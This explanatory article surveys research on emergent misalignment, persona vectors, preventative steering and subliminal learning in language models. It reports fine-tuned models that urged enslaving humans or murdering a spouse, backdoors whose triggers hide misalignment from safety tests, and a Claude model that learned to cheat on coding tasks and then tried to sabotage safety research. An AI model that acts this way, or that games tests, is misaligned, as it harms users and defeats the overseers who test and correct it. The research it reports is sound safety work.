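The finding grew out of Jan Betley and Owain Evans's work on models that describe their own behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers asked one of their models trained on insecure code to rate its own alignment, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, but it gave malicious answers when the researchers moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

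The first paper, by Betley, the MATS fellow Daniel Tan and colleagues, appeared in February 2025.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (the journal version), Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so for more than 80% of new requests.

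The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. Its misaligned answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband have him killed.

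The team had selected those eight questions, so the 5.9% rate that Quanta Magazine reported for a larger set is probably a better guide to the model's general behaviour.

Rates also differed between models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the main questions about 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. Evans suggests a reason in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026. To recognise why the training answers are bad, a model has to detect the flaw and infer that the user did not ask for it and may be fooled. Weaker models may fail to do one of these things.

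### What the controls ruled out

Models trained on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code mattered. In another control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a computer security class. Most of the misalignment disappeared. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind an answer matters as well as its content.

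The researchers also compared the insecure-code models with jailbroken ones, which they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied with such requests but seldom gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to ordinary questions more often.

A last variation used a *backdoor*, a hidden condition that switches a behaviour on. The researchers trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A safety test that didn't include the trigger would not reveal the misalignment.

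### What the journal version added

The paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 with results for GPT-4.1 and new experiments on how misalignment develops. Betley and colleagues trained two versions of an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and tested them every 10 steps. The versions began to differ in coding before step 40 and in alignment around step 40. Coding performance kept improving after that, so the researchers inferred that stopping training early would not be a simple remedy.

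They also fine-tuned the base version of the model, which had never been trained to act as a helpful assistant. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program for it to complete. It still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, so broad misalignment does not require prior safety training. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers, such as code that makes a web page display "join my cult", are both insecure and malicious.

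Another dataset contained no code. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and removed the instruction before using the sequences as training data. Many of the sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Asking for answers inside a Python template also increased misalignment in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had previously seemed unaffected.

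### Smaller and cleaner examples

Two other MATS fellows, Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, worked with Neel Nanda to produce the effect more reliably. (Edward Turner is not Alex Turner, who led the work on steering.) They called their models *model organisms*, after the simple animals that biologists breed to study disease. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports.

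These datasets caused misalignment more effectively than insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) cites the fellows' paper as finding that models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with half a billion parameters. The high coherence largely answers the objection that emergent misalignment is a by-product of damaged models writing nonsense.

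In a companion paper, the fellows looked for a direction in the activations that corresponded to misalignment, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. They found one using a difference in means, and could reduce or induce misalignment by editing activations along it. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This suggested a common mechanism, although all three datasets consisted of advice.

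### A persona already in the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the most detailed evidence for the villain explanation. They first widened the training data to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 requests in each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

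They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They added each one to the original model's activations and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misalignment. The strongest was active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. They named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others were active on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

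Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the main comparison, the feature's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them bad. They suggest that training on wrong answers strengthens a bad character, because that character makes wrong answers more likely, and that the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too.

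An experiment with a reasoning model also supports this explanation. When the researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". Reinforcement learning gave the model only a score and no malicious text to copy, so it must have found the behaviour largely by itself.

The study also supports the use of sparse autoencoders, which had disappointed researchers at Google DeepMind a few months earlier. Wang and colleagues say they progressed faster with the autoencoders than with simpler methods, but concede that the task was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

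In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Harmless facts and inductive backdoors

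If fine-tuning selects a character, training data could make a model misaligned without containing anything bad. A team that included MATS fellows tested this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as his fondness for Wagner. None of the facts identifies him on its own, and none concerns politics. The model still gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. In another version, the facts made up only 3% of the data and had distinctive formatting. The model behaved normally unless a question used that formatting.

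The same team trained models to use 19th-century names for birds. Some of these models then behaved as if it were the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The researchers found this by accident, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that it happens with some models and not others.

With an *inductive backdoor*, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour it sets off, as neither appears in the training data. In the paper's example, training gave a model the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Searching the training data for malicious examples would not reveal such a backdoor.

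### Why a model might not learn only the narrow task

The persona account doesn't fully explain why the misalignment is broad, since a model could satisfy its training by writing insecure code and staying helpful otherwise. Evans argues that such a character has almost no precedent in the text the model learned from, whereas people who are bad in many ways are common there. In an earlier talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) also pointed out that the training rewards malice in one area and does nothing to preserve good behaviour in others.

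Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tested whether the general solution really is easier to learn. To obtain a narrow one for comparison, they added a penalty to the training loss. For the medical data, it has this general form:

Loss = *L*(bad medical advice) + *β* × KL(other subjects)

*L* is the usual loss on the training answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and *β* sets the strength of this penalty. With the penalty, a model could learn only the narrow task. But the general solution reached a lower loss on the training task, withstood small disturbances better and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

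Surprisingly, general malice is better than a specialised habit at producing bad medical advice. A commenter on the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offered a possible reason: the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and each one it misses raises its loss sharply. Suppose both solutions normally give the next word of the training answer a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. If the narrow one overlooks 1% of medical questions and gives the word a probability of one in a million there, its loss on those is 13.8, and its average rises to 0.82. A model that is always malicious doesn't have to recognise medical questions, so its average stays at 0.69.

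Broad misalignment could depend on how much of the model the training can change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA adapter in Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code. Broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, and full fine-tuning produced none. A small adapter may lack the capacity to learn a specialised habit and so reuse an existing direction for bad behaviour. This explanation fits the efficiency argument, but it can't be complete, because Edward Turner and Soligo's team did produce broad misalignment with full fine-tuning.

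### How much depends on the data and the test

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data before any fine-tuning took place:

*d* = 1 − cos(*a*, *μ*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, *a* is the original model's activation for the prompt and *μ* is its average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

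Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets but not their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The shared direction was less general than it had seemed. In the model Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

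This is strong evidence against a single direction behind all emergent misalignment. The case against personas is weaker. Li and colleagues told unmodified models to be evil and found no consistent link between distance and harm, so they concluded that fine-tuning works differently from the prompt. But that finding is an average over widely varying results, and in Olmo the evil prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Their main result would also fit a persona that comes out more strongly on familiar kinds of question.

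Other critics question how emergent misalignment is measured. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model's score can reflect faults it already had and a general loss of ability, as well as new misbehaviour. It introduces a benchmark that compares each fine-tuned model with the original model and with a matched model trained on harmless data. It describes the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

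The word "broad" is also disputed, since bad medical advice may not seem very different from bad advice on other subjects. Soligo replied in a forum discussion that this is a question of definitions, and that her team counts a change of subject as a new domain.

### Objections from the *Nature* referees

The journal's *Peer Review File* contains a long argument between the researchers and a sceptical referee. The referee noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the larger question set only about 3% of the time or less. The researchers cited higher rates for GPT-4.1 and the results from bad-advice datasets. They also argued that the exact rate matters little when a model sometimes tells users to kill themselves. This is a reasonable point about safety, but it doesn't help explain the effect.

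The referee also thought it unrealistic that anyone would train a product on insecure code. The best reply came from researchers at Anthropic, who trained a Claude model on coding much as the company normally does, with some tasks it could cheat on. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the model learned to cheat, then misbehaved in unrelated ways and tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase. A similar test at OpenAI had a milder outcome. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment questions but became more deceptive.

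The referee's main complaint was that the result lacked novelty. Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction for refusal, so the referee was not surprised that narrow training could remove refusals generally. The researchers replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their models gave malicious answers to innocent ones, and that the jailbroken models they used as controls behaved quite differently.

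Later work has made that distinction less sharp. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in particular areas such as cybersecurity, and found that this could cause emergent misalignment too. According to Evans, Anthropic has also found some unintended misalignment in models it trained, for internal testing, to comply with every request. Refusal and misalignment are evidently more closely connected than the researchers' reply implied, though neither result shows that the refusal direction explains emergent misalignment.

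### Prevention and newer models

Several remedies work on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw misalignment only when at least 25% of the health data, or 75% of the code, was bad. However, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, too little for the test questions to detect misalignment. They also repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with 35 more training steps. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and training on good health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced it to 0.5%. Rao and colleagues found that the benefit of such quick repairs largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

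Remedies can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Evans and colleagues, including Tan, tested dilution with good data, retraining on good data, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that context. The treated models seemed almost fully aligned until a prompt resembled the original bad data. In one test, the team trained a model on recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked the same about the maritime industry.

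Stopping training earlier may work better than the *Nature* paper suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually master the task before they become misaligned, and that early stopping prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Where developers could not stop early, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Anthropic's fellows developed another approach, steering the model during training. Developers also have to watch where their training data come from, since *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through apparently meaningless numbers.

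How vulnerable current models are depends on the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The MATS fellows showed that training on bad advice can cause it in much smaller models, and Li and colleagues produced it in Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026. Less is publicly known about the leading closed models, because outsiders can fine-tune them only where the company allows it. When Betley's team revised its paper, GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune, and it was the most strongly affected of the OpenAI models the team tested.

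## What are persona vectors, and can they prevent unwanted traits?

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Adding an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterward can stop a model from learning much of that trait from bad training data. The protection is often incomplete, and in some later tests it did little to prevent hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

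Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi led the original study as Anthropic fellows. Their mentor was Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at the company.

### The project the fellows abandoned

In May 2025 the fellows were looking for the causes of emergent misalignment. They trained sparse autoencoders on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. They then looked for the features that the fine-tuning had strengthened most.

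One feature in Llama was active on jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil character, and one in Qwen was active on fictional villains such as Sauron. Switching off ten such features in a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer and left the models coherent. But the fellows were surprised that the features also grew stronger, though less so, in models trained on good medical advice.

They stopped when they learned that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had done similar work on GPT-4o, but later published their own partial results and the autoencoders. Their study of persona vectors used the same two models but started from a named trait, so they did not have to search through thousands of unlabelled features.

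### From a description to a vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents the study, which concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The fellows also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the research, describes how their automated pipeline works:

1. A researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short description. For evil, the description mentions clear, harmful intent towards others.
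2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, such as how people should treat animals.
3. The model under study answers each question ten times under each system prompt.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the pipeline separates the answers that show it from those that do not.
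5. The pipeline averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other.

At a given layer, the persona vector is

*v* = mean of *a*(answers with the trait) − mean of *a*(answers without it)

where *a* is the average activation over an answer's tokens. This is a difference in means, as in Contrastive Activation Addition. Panickssery and colleagues took the activations at a single answer letter, whereas the fellows used whole written answers. To check each vector, the fellows added it to the model's activations. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the hallucination vector made it invent information.

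The pipeline can work even when a small model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) used a Qwen model with about a billion parameters to write them and applied the resulting vectors to Llama 3 8B. Llama scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark with the vectors, compared with 8.39 with a simple prompt.

### Detecting a change before the model answers

A persona vector can give warning of a trait before the model starts to answer. The fellows wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees, then measured the activation along the vector at the last token of the prompt. The higher the value, the more strongly the answer tended to show the trait.

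Persona vectors seem to predict some traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) later tested how well they predict a model's behaviour from its system prompt. The vectors accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but just under 60% in sycophancy and only 34% in hallucination.

*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* extended the idea to 2,940 simulated conversations with a larger model, Gemma 2 27B. Using directions derived from personality vectors, the paper found that the model took on its users' personalities without being told to, for example becoming more ironic with ironic users.

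### Flagging training data

The fellows also used persona vectors to predict what a dataset would do to a model before they trained on it. They compared each answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given by itself, and called the result the *projection difference*:

Δ*P* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ)] · *v̂*

Here *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ is the answer in the dataset, *y*′ᵢ is the model's own answer, and *v̂* is the persona vector scaled to length one. Suppose an answer in the dataset measures 5 on the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answer measures 4, the difference is only 1 and training should change little. If it measures 0, the difference is 5 and the same training answer pushes the model much more strongly towards sycophancy.

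Across eight datasets, the trait tended to increase more after training when the projection difference was larger. The fellows then tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples that scored highest for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the lowest-scoring samples usually showed less.

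This pattern held even after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait, so the method can find problems that someone reading the data would miss. For example, some requests for romantic roleplay scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. The drawback is that the model must first answer every prompt in the dataset.

### Steering after training or during it

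To test remedies, the fellows built datasets that gave models bad traits. Some of the datasets contained nothing openly malicious. For example, a set of wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to hallucinate.

The fellows first tried subtracting the persona vectors for unwanted traits whenever the fine-tuned model wrote an answer. This reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, so they tried *preventative steering*, which adds the vectors during fine-tuning and leaves them out afterwards. Anthropic compares this method to a vaccine and reports that it limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

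Chen and Arditi gave a clearer comparison in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning these facts also made it hallucinate more. They then adjusted each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level.

| Stage or method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
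| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector | 37% |
| Adding the vector during fine-tuning | 79% |

Preventative steering kept most of the new knowledge, though it still cost 14 percentage points. MMLU scores did not fall.

### Why adding an unwanted direction can help

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that its predictions fit the training answers. Suppose the model's activation along the evil direction is 1, but the answers fit best when it is 5. Ordinary training raises the model's own value towards 5. If the researchers add 4 during training, the total is already 5, so training doesn't need to raise the model's own value. When they remove the 4 afterwards, that value is still 1.

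This explanation from Anthropic is incomplete. In *Shifting the Gradient*, a study supported by MATS, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured which way training pushes the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. Without a defence, evil data pushed them further along the evil vector. With the vector added at the main strength of 2, training pushed them the opposite way. In the example above, this is like adding 6 instead of 4. The total is then 7, so training lowers the model's own value.

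The training loss also supports this. If the vector only supplied a change that the data required, adding it should lower the loss. The loss did fall at low steering strengths and was lowest at 0.75, but the protection was weak at that strength. On a scale of 0 to 100, ordinary training gave the model an evil score of 91.7. Steering reduced this to 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. At strengths of 2 and 9, the loss was higher than without steering.

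Grant and colleagues also altered the push directly, without adding a vector. Forcing it away from evil during one round of training on evil data reduced the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil on normal data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, but made the model much less coherent. The direction of the push explains only part of the protection from preventative steering, because the protection weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed that part of the training signal.

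### Costs that MMLU does not measure

One reader questioned Anthropic's claim about general ability because a chart seemed to show MMLU falling from about 58% to 50%. Later evidence mostly supports the fellows. When they steered a model towards evil while training it on correct medical advice, it scored 72.3%, almost exactly its score before training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed.

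However, a model can keep its general knowledge and still fail to learn what the training was meant to teach. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. An ideal defence would block the evil and let the model learn the capitals. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals, and preventative steering cut this to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning the capitals.

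Tang and colleagues tested whether steering also affects refusal. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised every trait score to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest steering, and how often the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful compliance, unsteered | Harmful compliance, steered |
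|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was welcome, because training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened the models' refusals and steering restored them. The sycophancy vector had small effects that varied across safety tests. On Llama, for instance, harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell slightly on another test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

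Grant and colleagues also had little success against hallucination. Preventative steering lowered the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 on Qwen3 4B. Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the new-facts experiment. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, while both later teams steered at only one. The later teams also trained on openly hallucinated answers, which probably teach a model to hallucinate more strongly than true but unfamiliar facts do.

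### Changing the training prompt instead

Inoculation prompting has a similar effect but uses written instructions, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which are added only to the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this could reduce sycophancy, toxic language and cheating on tasks. Anthropic has described preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting. Prompting is easier because it only requires changing the training data and works on closed models that outsiders can fine-tune.

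Neither prompting nor steering is better in every case. When Grant and colleagues set the two to have similar side effects, they protected Qwen2.5 7B from the evil trait about equally well. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8. Steering was much better at removing a trait the model already had. In one such test, it lowered the evil score by 28.2 points compared with undefended training, while a fixed prompt lowered it by 4.8 points.

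*Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, a SPAR project by Aansh Samyani, favours steering over inoculation prompting. In a maths task, steering left Gemma 2B less sycophantic than prompting did, without reducing its ability. It also left less of a backdoor, meaning the sycophancy was less likely to return when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. The project's results on emergent misalignment are weaker. A commenter pointed out that the undefended models were misaligned only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time, on a test with eight questions.

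The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that, after inoculation prompting, a prompt that merely resembles the training instruction can bring back the bad behaviour.

### Traits that resist steering

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the widest survey of persona vectors so far in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, testing 53 traits on Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if adding the vector brought it out, and intractable if neither was true.

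Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and 1 intractable, while gpt-oss had only 18 steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable. The pipeline produced no vector for the remaining trait, evil, because gpt-oss refused to write the evil answers. A vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss did work on the original, although the original model still refused some requests in its chain of thought. The pipeline can therefore fail on well-defended models even when the direction exists.

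Such directions seem to form partly before the last stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors informative at different points in pretraining and after later stages of training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* moved a misalignment direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it also suggests that part of the persona comes from pretraining.

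### Does a vector measure a trait or a style?

Researchers name a vector after the trait they asked for, but it may represent something else. Grant and colleagues made vectors for talking like a pirate and for writing in capitals, and adding these during training reduced both habits. A vector can therefore pass the usual tests and represent only a style. This is a particular concern for the evil vector, because it comes from the answers of a model told to play an evil AI, which may be more theatrical than real malice.

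Some results are hard to explain by style alone. The vectors predict behaviour before the model starts writing, and they helped flag conversations that did not openly show the trait. In the new-facts experiment, the hallucination vector changed how readily the model made things up.

But a single vector may not capture a whole trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that persona directions helped detect harmful behaviour across different datasets, but that sycophancy fell into two clusters. Detectors worked well within each cluster but poorly across them.

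The meaning of a direction can also depend on the character the model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction for how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that trait vectors also differ between personas. Monitoring may therefore become less reliable when developers need it most, as a model moves away from its normal character.

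The evidence best fits the view that a persona vector represents a mixture. It captures an average difference between two ways of answering, which can include the trait, its usual style and related habits such as refusing.

### Keeping the assistant in character

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a project of both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, measures how far a model has moved from its normal assistant character, so researchers don't have to name each bad trait in advance. Lambert explains in *Lecture 13* that the researchers extracted vectors for more than 275 characters and found that the main difference between them was how much they resembled the assistant.

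Conversations that resemble therapy can gradually pull a model away from this character. The proposed remedy, *activation capping*, acts only when the model has moved too far:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant direction with length one, and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. If *τ* is 5, the method leaves an activation that measures 7 along *v* unchanged and adds 3 to one that measures 2. In one long conversation, a model without the cap wrote "I want it to be just us, forever", while the capped model warned the user that isolation was unhealthy.

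### Use by AI developers

Anthropic has used persona vectors to study why its own models sometimes act recklessly. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes vectors for perfectionist, cautious and analytical traits. Steering the model towards these traits made it deliberate more and reduced destructive actions by about 5% to 6%. Steering it towards peaceful and relaxed moods had the opposite effect.

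In the report itself, Anthropic describes vectors for the model's recognition that it is being tested, which it made from automatically written pairs of prompts. Suppressing these vectors in an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Both examples come from safety testing, and there is little public evidence that companies use preventative steering to train their commercial models.

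## How can a model pass on a trait through data that never mention it?

A language model can pick up another model's traits by learning to imitate text that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. It occurs mainly when both models started from the same weights. A trait slightly changes what the first model writes, even on unrelated subjects, and a second model that learns to reproduce those changes tends to acquire the trait too. The strength of the effect depends heavily on the trait, the model and the training settings.

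The Anthropic fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the first study, and *Nature* published a version in April 2026.

### Owls and numbers

AI developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. This practice, known as *distillation*, can produce a cheaper version of a model. Developers often filter the teacher's output first to remove anything unwanted. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that filtering may not be enough. Their main experiment had five steps:

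1. Tell a GPT-4.1 model that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The researchers repeated this with other animals and with trees. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version. The comparison matters because training on numbers could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals.

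The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

The researchers then used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Its student still became misaligned after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. In a test with maths solutions, they kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The misaligned teacher's student again gave harmful answers, while students of aligned teachers did not. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student advised murder, and Live Science took the title of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from that answer.

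### Ruling out a hidden message

The filters might have missed subtle references to the trait. To check this, the researchers read many examples themselves and asked language models to identify the trait from the data. They also put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Tests with different models suggest that a trait passes through shared weights rather than a hidden meaning in the numbers. Any capable student should be able to learn a hidden meaning, but numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student and not those of a Qwen2.5 student. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a partly trained model. If so, the exception is further evidence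 that shared weights matter.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting weights matter. It applies when teacher and student begin with identical weights and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent towards matching the teacher's output, that step moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs.

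The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

1. Call the change in the teacher's weights *d*. On a given input, it changes the teacher's output by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly the output responds to each weight.
2. The student still has the original weights, so the gap between the two outputs is also *Jd*.
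3. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much it would help close the gap. With a learning rate of *η*, the student's step is *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*.
4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

*s* · *d* = *η*‖*Jd*‖²

A square is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its output for that input. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) shows that the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by ‖*s*‖² − 2(*s* · *d*), where *s* is the student's step and *d* is the teacher's change. This is negative if the overlap, *s* · *d*, is positive and the step is small enough.

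Suppose a model has two weights, and training it to prefer owls changes them by (0.1, 0.2). This is the teacher. The student starts from the original weights and is trained to match the teacher's output on a prompt about numbers. The gradient of that output with respect to the weights is (3, −1), so the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.1 × (3, −1), or (0.03, −0.01). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the squared distance between the two models' weights still falls from 0.05 to 0.049.

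If the student had started from different weights, a change in its weights would affect its output differently. Step 4 would then multiply two different quantities instead of squaring one, so the result could be negative.

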